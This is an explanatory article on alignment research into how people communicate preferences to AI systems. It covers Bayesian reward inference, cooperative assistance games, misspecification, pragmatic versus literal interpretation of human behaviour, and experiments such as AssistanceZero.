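# Communicating preferences to AI systems efficiently and robustly

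## What it takes to tell a machine what you want

Anyone who gives a task to an AI system, whether a robot or a language model, has to convey what would count as doing it well. People do this by demonstrating the task, giving an instruction, writing down a goal for the system to pursue, choosing between options or answering questions. Each of these is a channel for preferences. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about two properties of a channel. Efficiency is how much the system learns about a person's preferences per unit of that person's effort. Robustness is how little the person loses when the system's assumptions are wrong. The two tend to conflict, and a small amount of mathematics shows why.

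### Rewards, features and beliefs

A reward function assigns every outcome a number for how good the person considers it. It is usually computed from features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome, and in the simplest case it is a weighted sum of them. Suppose a robot carries plates across a kitchen, and its owner counts each minute as −1 and each close pass by a lit stove as −4. A three-minute trip with one close pass scores −7 and a five-minute trip with none scores −5, so she prefers the slower trip. The robot may be able to measure both features without knowing their weights, in which case learning her preferences means learning those two numbers.

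The assistant begins with a belief that assigns a probability to each reward function it considers possible. When the person does something, the assistant revises the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the person's action would have been if that candidate were the true reward function, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

The multiplication needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person with given preferences would behave. Most work of this kind uses one that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, as Hadfield-Menell (2021) notes in his Berkeley thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. It treats people as noisy choosers:

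probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action here includes both its immediate reward and the reward it leads to later. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to never making a mistake.

For example, an assistant might start out thinking that someone is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea. It assumes that her preferred drink is worth 1 to her, that the other is worth 0, and that β is 1. A coffee lover would then choose coffee with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a tea lover would choose it with probability 0.27. If she chooses coffee, the assistant multiplies each of these probabilities by the prior of 0.5 and rescales, which gives a probability of 0.73 that she is a coffee lover. A second coffee would raise that to 0.88, while a tea would return it to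 0.5. How much the assistant learns from her choices depends on the β it assumed beforehand. With β = 3, the first coffee alone would have raised the probability to 0.95, and with β = 0 the probability would have stayed at 0.5.

Some things cannot be inferred this way. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the choice probabilities, so choices show how much better one option is than another but not how good either is. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so choices cannot distinguish someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from someone who cares a little but chooses carefully.

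### The assistance game

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses planning, which starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in relying on this method to get machines to do what people want. The first is easy to fix. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts her reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes she acts as if nobody were watching. If she wants the robot to learn, she would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are than to make coffee briskly while it watches.

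Their remedy was to model the person and the machine as partners in one game, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these ingredients:

- a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible preferences, each labelled by a parameter θ, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
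- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know the distribution it came from. At every step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, the human's. On the AI-safety podcast AXRP in 2021, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games, in which the person might, for example, still be learning what she likes.

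Because the human and the robot share the same payoff, the human gains whenever the robot understands her better. This gives them a reason to teach and learn without any rule telling them to. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that the human player teaches the robot in the solutions to larger versions of the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this game with the economist's problem of an employer and an employee, where the employee has desires of his own. In the game, all conflict comes from missing information, because a designer who could write down the right reward function could program it into the robot. This assumes that the machine reliably pursues whatever reward function it receives.

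"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any mix. The robot sees what she made and can then produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. Suppose too that the robot knows this and starts out treating every θ as equally likely. If she makes two staples, θ must lie between 0 and 1/3. The paper proves that the robot then does best by acting on the average value of θ under its beliefs, here 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

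The robot's output is worth about 67 to her on average over all values of θ. With no signal, the robot would make the even split, which is worth 50, and if it knew θ exactly, its output would be worth about 68. Her one three-way choice conveys nearly everything that matters because the robot has only three options. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that, in general, what an assistant needs to learn about a person depends less on her goals than on what the assistant can do and where it will do it. A system that only designs computer chips doesn't need to learn most of her preferences.

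The robot in this example does well because it knows her habit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the optimal pair of strategies in an assistance game is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and that programming both the human and the robot to follow such a plan is infeasible in reality. The game also assumes that the person's preferences are fixed and that she knows them. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell conceded that these assumptions don't describe people accurately, but defended the game as a closely related problem on which theorists can make progress.

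### Why information about values is scarce

An assistant needs to know how the world will respond to its actions and which of the possible results are better. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he calls the first objective information and the second normative information. He thinks separating them may be the main way assistance games help with the most serious risks from AI.

A robot can detect errors in its model of physics more easily than errors in its objective. If it has the physics wrong, it pushes a box, sees it slide further than predicted, and corrects itself. But when the objective is wrong, the box ends up where the robot intended, and nothing about the box shows that the owner wanted it elsewhere. This is why Hadfield-Menell said in the Future of Life Institute interview that getting physics wrong is much better, at least by default, than getting the objective wrong. In his thesis,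 he makes the point more formally, stating that a learner with unlimited data can recover how its environment works but cannot recover the goal without a further assumption about how goals and behaviour relate.

Observing the person more does not remove the need for that assumption. On AXRP, he gave the example of a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what someone is about to do. Even if a scientist proved that it causes the action, the recording would not show whether the pattern is anticipation of ice cream, which reflects something the person wants, or the trigger for a tic that she dislikes and cannot stop.

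So normative information has to come from people, and they can supply only so much. Specifying a system fully would mean saying what it should do in response to everything it could observe. Nobody can think through all those cases, and very strange situations are hard even to imagine. Working out what one wants also takes time and can be unpleasant. Hadfield-Menell therefore concludes that even in an ideal assistance game, the assistant should not learn the whole reward function, because past some point the burden of answering outweighs the benefit to the person.

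He illustrated the imbalance with a remark by Alex Hanna, then at Google Research, that a large language model may have trillions of parameters while only hundreds of decisions go into selecting its training data. The comparison is loose because, as he admitted, text is full of information about what people value, though a system that only learns to predict text does not use that information as guidance. He concludes that the less people have told an assistant about what they want, the more it should hold back, for instance by changing the world more slowly.

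### Codes and demonstrations

If people can give so little information, they can pack more into what they do give, but this is risky. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Hadfield-Menell that if the human in an assistance game can type, she could type out her reward function and let the robot do everything else. Hadfield-Menell agreed that this was a solution and that it was worrying. When symbols take no effort to send, a code can carry as much detail about preferences as the person is able to encode. But the meaning of the symbols is arbitrary, so the sender and reader must use the same code. If they don't, there is no limit on how bad the result can be, and with many codes a small change is enough to make the assistant pursue the opposite of what she wants.

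He contrasted this with plain demonstration, where the person does the task and the robot copies her. Demonstration conveys less information, but it assumes only that people do roughly what they want. The harm from a mistake is also somewhat related to its size, which gives at least a theoretical bound on the loss.

Suppose an assistant must go to one of four destinations in a row, numbered 0 to 3, and its loss is its distance from the one the person wanted. Two bits (00, 01, 10 or 11) are enough to name any destination exactly. If the assistant inverts the bits, it goes to 3 when she meant 0, and the losses for the four destinations are 3, 1, 1 and 3, an average of 2. No other one-to-one misreading of the four codes has a higher average loss. An assistant that ignored her and picked at random would lose 1.25 on average, and one that always went to destination 1 would lose 1. So an assistant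 that inverts her exact description does worse than one that receives no description.

Suppose instead that she walks from 0 to the place she wants and the assistant copies the route. If it drops or adds one step, it ends up one place off, so the loss is 1.

The gap widens with the number of destinations. With 1,024 destinations, ten signals still name any one exactly, while walking there can take more than a thousand steps. But an inverted reader now ends up 512 places off on average, and misreading just the leading signal also leads to a destination 512 places off, while a dropped step still causes an error of only one place.

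The example favors demonstration because it lets the copier make only small errors. A robot that mistook her left for its right would also go badly wrong when copying a route. The route is robust because each of her steps brings her closer to where she wants to be, so the steps mean something without any prior agreement. Movement alone does not guarantee this. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to AXRP that someone in a maze who can go left, go right or stay put could ignore the maze and use those moves as binary digits to spell out her reward function. She would then have replaced the problem of specifying her preferences with what he called a "preference specification specification problem".

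Hadfield-Menell's thesis considers a case where both styles are available. A person and a robot face several options whose rewards neither of them knows. In each round she suggests an option, the robot chooses one, and only she sees whether it produced a reward. Her suggestions have no direct effect, so she can use them as a code, suggesting the last option again if it was rewarded and a different one if it was not. A robot that knows this convention learns every reward and can perform as well as if it saw the rewards directly. A robot that assumes the reverse convention mistakes every success for a failure, and in the worst case the pair ends up minimising her reward. She can also simply suggest whatever has done best so far. A robot that mostly follows her most frequent suggestion and occasionally tries each of the others will eventually settle on the best option with anyone who favours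 the best performer to date, though Hadfield-Menell notes that this may take arbitrarily long.

A robot's strategy can therefore serve many different people slowly or one kind of person very well. He suspects that the most promising situations are those where a person's actions both inform the assistant and matter directly to her, because her direct stake keeps the meaning of those actions stable.

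### Three kinds of misspecification

A mismatched code is an example of misspecification, an error in what the assistant assumes. The error can be in the stated goal, the model of the human or the list of features. Hadfield-Menell illustrates all three with a coffee-making robot.

A person's written goal can differ from what she wants. Suppose she ranks coffee drinks by taste, cost and caffeine, and leaves a robot to buy the beans. The robot finds a black market whose growers use destructive farming practices, buys cheaper beans there, and spends the savings on better brewing equipment. The coffee tastes slightly better, so the result is an improvement by her written goal, but she would gladly give up the better taste to undo the black-market purchases. An assistant can guard against this by treating a written goal as evidence about her preferences rather than as a definitive statement of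 them.

The human model is wrong when a person's preferences are among the candidates but she does not behave as the assistant assumes. In the thesis, the person is new to coffee and tries different drinks to find out what she likes. A robot that assumes she already knows will mistake each experiment for a settled taste. Hadfield-Menell measured the effect of such mistakes in simulations of the suggestion game, with four options, rewards of 0 or 1, and 50 rounds. One simulated learner usually suggested whichever option had given the best rewards so far. Compared with leaving her alone, a robot trained to expect such a learner raised her total reward by about 2, while a robot that took her for an expert with occasional lapses lowered it by about 4. Help based on the wrong human model can therefore be worse than no help, though simulations with such simple programs are weak evidence of how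 large the effect would be with real people.

A feature is missing when the assistant can't represent something the person cares about. For example, a person on a weekly calorie budget usually orders a rich drink but switches to a light one when she expects a heavy dinner. An assistant that can't represent the budget eventually concludes that the light orders are mistakes and starts making rich drinks every day. More evidence can't correct this, because under Bayes' rule a reward function that was never among the candidates keeps a probability of zero. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell gave Facebook as a real example, since the company could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

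The missing feature is also hard for the robot to detect. Suppose she orders the rich drink on 80 per cent of mornings. With β = 1, the noisy-choice formula reproduces that share exactly if the rich drink is worth 1.39 more to her than the light one, and it treats the other 20 per cent of her orders as errors. That conclusion is wrong even though the formula fits her orders perfectly, and observing more orders will only make the robot more certain of it. Filan asked whether a machine could ever tell a person who is being irrational from a person who is responding to something the machine cannot see. Hadfield-Menell answered that in at least some cases it cannot, because the same behaviour can come from odd preferences pursued sensibly or ordinary preferences pursued badly.

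## The case for machines that expect to be taught

People can often make their behaviour less ambiguous when they know that someone is learning from them. A cook who wants her new helper to realise that dinner is soup might start with the one ingredient that only the soup needs, even if slicing the bread first would be more convenient. Researchers call this pedagogic behaviour, meaning that she acts to teach the helper as well as to make dinner.

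Some researchers think that assistants should expect to be taught in this way. An assistant that reads a person's actions literally infers her preferences on the assumption that she is simply doing the task. One that reads them pragmatically assumes that she is teaching, so the actions she passed over count as evidence too. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics. When a friend says she ate some of the biscuits, a listener concludes that she left a few, because otherwise she would have said "all". Proponents argue that if people choose informative actions whenever they know an assistant is learning from them, a pragmatic assistant learns more from each action. Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that solutions in which the person teaches can be substantially more efficient than methods based on imitation.

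### Working out what a teacher would do

A person teaching a robot has to predict what it will conclude from her action. The robot then has to work out what she expected it to conclude, she can take account of that in turn, and so on without end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had avoided this regress by assuming that both players were rational and had coordinated before the game began. Real people can't be relied on for either, and Fisac, Gates and colleagues wanted a solution that would suit them. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), they adapted a model from cognitive science in which a teacher tends to pick whatever will lead the learner to the right answer, and the learner knows this. In their version, the human follows the usual noisy-choice formula, except that the value of an action includes what the robot will do after seeing it. That value depends on how the robot reads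 the action, and how the robot should read it depends on the values of the actions. Fisac and colleagues therefore looked for a fixed point, meaning a way of acting and a way of reading that are consistent with each other, and computed it by working backwards from the end of the task. The human in their model wants the task finished and doesn't value informing the robot for its own sake, so she teaches only as far as it helps finish the task.

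One test used a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so she can't finish the soup without its help. On her second turn she does nothing. If she had wanted salad and had been teaching the robot, she would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup and helps her finish it. The literal robot sees the same moves but assumes that she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, so it fails to work out what she is making.

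With four possible recipes, the simulated pairs cooked the right one this often:

| How reliably the human chooses | She ignores the robot's learning and it reads literally | She teaches and it reads pragmatically |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| She never errs | 71% | 100% |

Teaching more than doubles the success rate when the human is fairly reliable, but it helps little when she is very erratic, because her actions are then mostly noise whatever she intends. These results come from simulated humans who follow the robot's model of them exactly, which is the most favourable condition possible.

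Fisac and colleagues also point out that there may be more than one fixed point. If a person asks for a blue or a red object by pressing a blue or a red button, using each button for the object of the other colour can work as well as matching the colours. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, and a robot would need to settle on the same one.

The other obstacle was computing time. To solve the original game, a planner had to consider every rule the human might follow, where a rule lists what she would do under each possible preference. With three available moves and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and each extra recipe triples the number. Malik and colleagues noticed that most of this search is unnecessary because the human knows what she wants. For each robot plan, the planner can work out her best reply separately for each recipe. In their kitchen with two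 ingredients and three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The old method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved six in a third of a second. The new method also lets the planner assume a human who makes mistakes.

The solutions to these games contained some surprising signals. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. She makes tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were working alone, but making bread or meat would be more likely to confuse the robot, because either ingredient could belong to either meal.

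The comparisons so far change both players at once, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the human teaching and how much from the robot expecting it. Malik and colleagues separated the two effects by pairing different simulated humans with different robots in a task with four recipes and three ingredients. Averaged over the robots, a human who taught got the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she sometimes made mistakes. A human who did not teach got it about 70 per cent of the time, or about 40 per cent if she also made mistakes.

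How the robot interpreted the human's choices mattered much less than whether she taught. When she taught without making mistakes, the pragmatic robots succeeded every time, as did a literal robot that assumed she made none. A literal robot that allowed for mistakes succeeded 75 per cent of the time. When she did not teach and chose unreliably, the pragmatic robots succeeded 36 and 41 per cent of the time and the literal ones 38 and 48 per cent. In this kitchen task, most of the benefit came from the human's teaching, and a robot could get much of it without expecting to be taught.

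It therefore matters whether real people teach. In a small pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people each cooked with two virtual robots. The experimenters described one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching. The student's advantage was marginal over all the tasks (p = 0.08) and clear only in the hardest case, with five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred the student. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes fastest. This is some evidence that people teach by default. But the participants were aged 18 to 25, ten of them had technical backgrounds, each task lasted only two moves, and the experimenters had told them that one robot expected to be taught.

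### A limit on literal reading

If literal robots can also benefit from teaching, the case for pragmatic robots needs a situation where literal ones can't. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) construct one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person and a robot have built a tower two blocks high and have two blocks left. She will place one, and the robot will see where it goes before placing the other. She wants either shape A, which needs both blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1.

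Lazarski and Fisac start with a person who ignores the assistant. If she wants A, a sideways block is her only good move. If she wants B, both moves are good, so she picks each with probability ½.

The literal reader assumes that it is watching this person. Let b be its belief in A before she moves. If she then places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in A = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

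This raises the robot's belief in shape A from 0.2 to only 0.33. Once she has played sideways, the robot should also play sideways if its belief in A is above ½, and on top otherwise. Since its belief is only 0.33, it puts its block on top and completes shape B.

If she instead puts a block on top, the robot reads her literally and assumes that someone who wanted A would never do this. It becomes certain that she wants B, puts the last block at the side, and completes B again. Both moves give her the wrong shape whenever b, the robot's initial belief in A, is below 1/3. This threshold comes from setting 2b/(1 + b) equal to ½.

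Taking more care wouldn't help the person get past this limit, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake. The limit arises because some moves are good for both goals. More generally, suppose that k moves are good for her goal, and that all of them are among the m moves that are good for a rival goal. Seeing one of the k moves can raise the literal reader's belief in her goal from b to only mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If k and m are equal, the belief stays at b, so the reader learns nothing from the move.

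Lazarski and Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible here because the person can't correct it. But this problem depends on the task's limits, since each player has only one block left and she can't remove a block or say "no". In a longer task, she would usually have more chances to correct the robot.

### How the pragmatic reader escapes

The next step is a person who knows she is dealing with a literal reader and takes its response into account. Suppose again that the robot's initial belief in A is 0.2, and suppose that it chooses its own moves slightly noisily, with β = 1. If she plays sideways, it follows with a sideways block 34 per cent of the time. If she plays on top, it follows with a sideways block 88 per cent of the time. Her expected scores are then:

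| | She plays sideways | She plays on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants B has no reason to prefer either move if they ignore the robot. If they consider what the robot will infer, they should play on top, because that move clearly shows they want B. A person who is teaching the robot therefore plays sideways only when they want A.

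The pragmatic reader assumes it is watching this teacher. If it takes her to be perfectly reliable, one sideways block raises its belief in A from 0.2 to 1, and it adds the second sideways block that completes the shape. If she is less reliable, the same formulas give a smaller increase, to about 0.71 if her β is 5 and only about 0.31 if her β is 1, which is still too low. Pragmatic reading therefore gets her out of the trap only if she is fairly consistent.

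It also depends on the teacher imagining a literal reader that sometimes errs. If that reader always made its best move, she would get shape B either way and would again have no reason to prefer one move to the other. With a β of 10 for the imagined reader, the differences in her expected score shrink to about 0.0025, and she would have to be extraordinarily precise to act on them. Lazarski and Fisac set this β to 1 in their numerical tests. They are free to choose it because the literal reader exists only in the pragmatic robot's calculations, but a real person may not imagine the same reader.

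They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategies for the whole game under three conditions:

- Every goal has at least one teaching move that is not a best teaching move for any other goal.
- Those moves cost nothing, so the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- Both players are perfectly rational, in the sense that both values of β go to infinity.

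In the proof, the robot identifies the goal after one move, and from then on the pair scores as much as a fully informed pair would, which is the most any strategy can achieve. When the first two conditions hold, finding the strategies takes about as much computation as planning for a known goal, which removes the computational problem that had held back earlier work.

The first condition is hard to meet because every goal needs its own move, so a game with more goals than the person has moves can't satisfy it. Lazarski and Fisac leave for later work the case where several goals share a move and the robot therefore learns only part of what it needs at each step.

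They tested this numerically on the two-shape game, without human participants, varying the robot's initial belief b and the person's reliability. As the person became more reliable, the literal reader's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), as the formula predicts, while the pragmatic reader's approached certainty, even from an initial belief of 0.01. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether people would act as teachers.

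Critics object that pragmatic reading is fragile because it goes wrong when the person isn't teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. The block game supports this reply only in part. Suppose 20 per cent of people want A, so a starting belief of 0.2 is accurate. The literal robot always builds B and satisfies 80 per cent of people. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone if they all teach. But if nobody teaches, half of those who want B will play sideways and get A, so the robot will satisfy only 60 per cent of people. In this game, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of people teach. However, it gives everyone a move that leads to the shape they want, which the literal robot does not. That matters most to people who know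 the move or can learn it.

### Scaling up to AssistanceZero

All of these games are tiny. In larger ones, the assistant can't list every goal and update a probability for each. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much bigger assistance game, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan of the house. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. That allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses one.

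They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a program's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. PPO worked well only when the assistant knew the plan. Without the plan, most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best variant built only about 7 per cent of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that the assistant had to learn two things at once from a very noisy signal, what the human wanted and how to help. They separated the two by extending AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching possible sequences of moves. This search requires the rewards and the other player's next move, and an assistant is given neither. They therefore trained a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each position and what the human will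 do next, and used these predictions in the search. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated human's block changes from 200 to 158.

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of human behaviour, and they compared eight. The two that simply maximised reward predicted real actions poorly and built much faster than people do, finishing nearly the whole house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real people. Three others imitated recordings of five people, who had built half of their houses alone and half with an experienced player's help. These models predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and they finished only 30 to 41 per cent. The remaining three combined imitation with search. The best predicted actions almost as well as the imitation models and finished 75 per cent, so the researchers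 used it to train their final assistant.

They then ran a study with 16 people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate such an expert. Participants gave AssistanceZero an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

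This is good evidence that an assistance game with a huge number of goals can produce a useful assistant, but weaker evidence that the approach beats other ways of training one. The imitation-trained assistant learned how to help from only nine recorded episodes, after first practising predicting human actions on 10,000 simulated ones. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with the full training that language models receive, in which people also rate the model's outputs, because they found that training hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

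The study also provides little evidence about pragmatic reading itself. Laidlaw and colleagues say their assistant learned to understand pragmatic communication, and a person who breaks one block so that the assistant removes the rest does seem to be teaching. But they built none of their eight human models to reason about what the assistant believes. If those models taught at all, it was because the recorded people had. An assistant that learns how people actually behave around a helper may therefore get some of the benefits of being taught, without the chain of imagined players that Lazarski and Fisac use.

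Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a similar game for language models but leave building it to future work. The moves would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user while another judged whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, since it would score well only by completing a task whose description it couldn't see. Such training would still depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

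### Learning a convention from scratch

A pragmatic assistant has to share a convention with the person it helps, and the work so far either computes the convention in advance or learns it from recordings. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask whether the person and the assistant can develop one as they go. Their version of the game repeats for T rounds. The person moves first in each round, and her preference may change between rounds.

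They measure success by regret, the gap between what the pair earns and what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over all T rounds. Their algorithms are guaranteed to earn 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of that benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold.

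The figure of 63 per cent comes from diminishing returns in the assistant's strategies. A strategy is like a menu that lists the assistant's response to each action the person might take. She picks the item that best fits what she wants today. Adding an item never hurts, but it helps less when the menu is already long. Efficient algorithms for choosing menus of this kind guarantee 63 per cent of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The person and the assistant may still do better in any particular game.

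If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as about T^(1/2), so four times as many rounds are enough to halve the average per round. The code translates sequences of her actions into strategies for the assistant. When she wants the assistant to change strategy, she uses her moves to spell out the new one. This is faster than having the assistant find it by trial and error, but it brings back the danger of mismatched codes.

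The person does most of the work. Each round, her algorithm uses all her past preferences to compute a plan for both players, and she carries out her half. The algorithm is designed to change the plan rarely, because the assistant has to relearn its part each time. Nobody would do this in their head, so the guarantee fits two programs better than a person and a program. The assistant's algorithm is more practical. It keeps a separate record for each of her possible actions and learns which response has worked well recently, without assuming that she is teaching or what her actions mean. But it has to see the reward after every round. That reward is the person's own judgement of how things went, so she has to supply it every time, which is the kind of effort an efficient channel is supposed to save her.

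## The case for taking people's behaviour at face value

An assistant often can't tell whether the person it is watching is teaching it or simply doing the task. It may mistakenly take a teacher's behaviour literally, or look for lessons in behaviour that wasn't meant to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that the second mistake never leaves the pair better off than the first, and suggested that a literal robot may therefore be the safer choice.

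In one of their examples, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from a single demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to choose grass or pavement, while a person who is teaching always chooses the grass. If the grass is off limits, both people keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be fine or off limits, and then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that the grass is fine to 1/3, because someone who was free to use it would still have taken the pavement half the time. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because someone teaching it would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. A robot that misjudges whether she was teaching will be too confident that the grass is off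 limits if it is pragmatic, and not confident enough if it is literal.

Adding some stakes shows what these errors cost. Suppose that a shortcut across the grass is worth 3 to her if the grass is fine and −1 if it is off limits, and that going round is worth 0. The literal robot takes the shortcut even after seeing her on the pavement, since 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 is still slightly above zero. The pragmatic robot takes it only if she walked on the grass. Their average scores are:

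| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches | 1 | 1.5 |
| She is just walking | 1 | 0.75 |

### The proof

The general result covers any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. Milli and Dragan define two people and two robots:

- H0, the literal person, does the task as if nobody were watching.
- R0, the literal robot, does the best it can on the assumption that it is paired with H0.
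- H1, the teaching person, adjusts her behaviour to R0, so that the two of them do at least as well as H0 and R0 would.
- R1, the pragmatic robot, does the best it can on the assumption that it is paired with H1.

Let U(H, R) be the payoff when person H is paired with robot R. This can be the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's guess about her preferences. The claim is that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

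and each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. R1 is the best possible partner for H1, so H1 does at least as well with R1 as with R0.
2. H1 improves on H0 when the partner is R0, so R0 does at least as well with H1 as with H0.
3. R0 is the best possible partner for H0, so H0 does at least as well with R0 as with R1.

Of the two mismatched pairs, H1 with R0 ranks above H0 with R1 in the chain, because a teacher (H1) chooses her behaviour for a literal robot (R0). A person who is just doing the task (H0) isn't trying to communicate, so a pragmatic robot (R1) infers meaning she didn't intend.

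The proof allows H1 to make mistakes, provided that her attempts to teach leave the pair no worse off than if she had ignored the robot, but it requires each robot to respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes it is working with. The same argument applies at higher levels of reasoning. A robot that expects a person to think k steps ahead is a safer partner for someone who thinks k + 1 steps ahead than a robot that expects k + 1 steps is for someone who thinks k steps ahead.

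The result does not say that literal reading wins when people teach. The first inequality says that the pragmatic robot does at least as well with a teacher. Nor does the result compare how much each error costs. In the grass example, reading a teacher literally costs 0.5 compared with reading her correctly, while mistaking an ordinary walker for a teacher costs only 0.25. If a share q of people teach, the pragmatic robot does better on average when

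q × (its gain with teachers) > (1 − q) × (its loss with everyone else)

which here means when more than a third of people teach. The ranking fixes neither the gain nor the loss, so it can't settle which robot to build for a known population. It is more useful to a designer who has no idea how people will behave and wants the best guarantee. The literal robot's worst result, U(H0, R0), is never below the pragmatic robot's worst result, U(H0, R1).

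### A test on human demonstrations

Real people may not match either H0 or H1, so the proof doesn't show how the two robots would do with them. Milli and Dragan tested this on existing data from *Showing versus Doing* (2016), in which Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people online to steer a marker across a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow goal tile earned 10 points, and white tiles didn't affect the score. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or dangerous, which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Stepping on a dangerous tile lost 2 points. Each point was worth two cents.

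After some practice, everyone played one round for each reward function, knowing which colours were safe. One group earned only their own points. The experimenters told the other group that a partner would watch their route, learn from it, and then cross a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus. Two people's data were incomplete, which left 29 in each group.

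The people with a partner did teach. They took routes through several safe colours and looped back over tiles they had already visited, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the other group. Both groups still earned about the same number of points. A standard learning program that interprets behaviour literally inferred the reward function more accurately from the teaching group's routes. This supports the middle inequality in the proof, since teaching helped a program that wasn't designed to account for it.

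Milli and Dragan gave the same routes to a literal robot and a pragmatic one, and counted how often each picked the right one of the eight reward functions. The pragmatic robot used a model of teaching from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In that model, the teacher earns the ordinary points plus a bonus whenever her move raises a literal observer's belief in the true reward function.

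As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot had no advantage even with people the experimenters had asked to teach. The literal robot did slightly better with them, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did better when simulated teachers followed the model exactly, so it lost its advantage because real teachers departed from the model.

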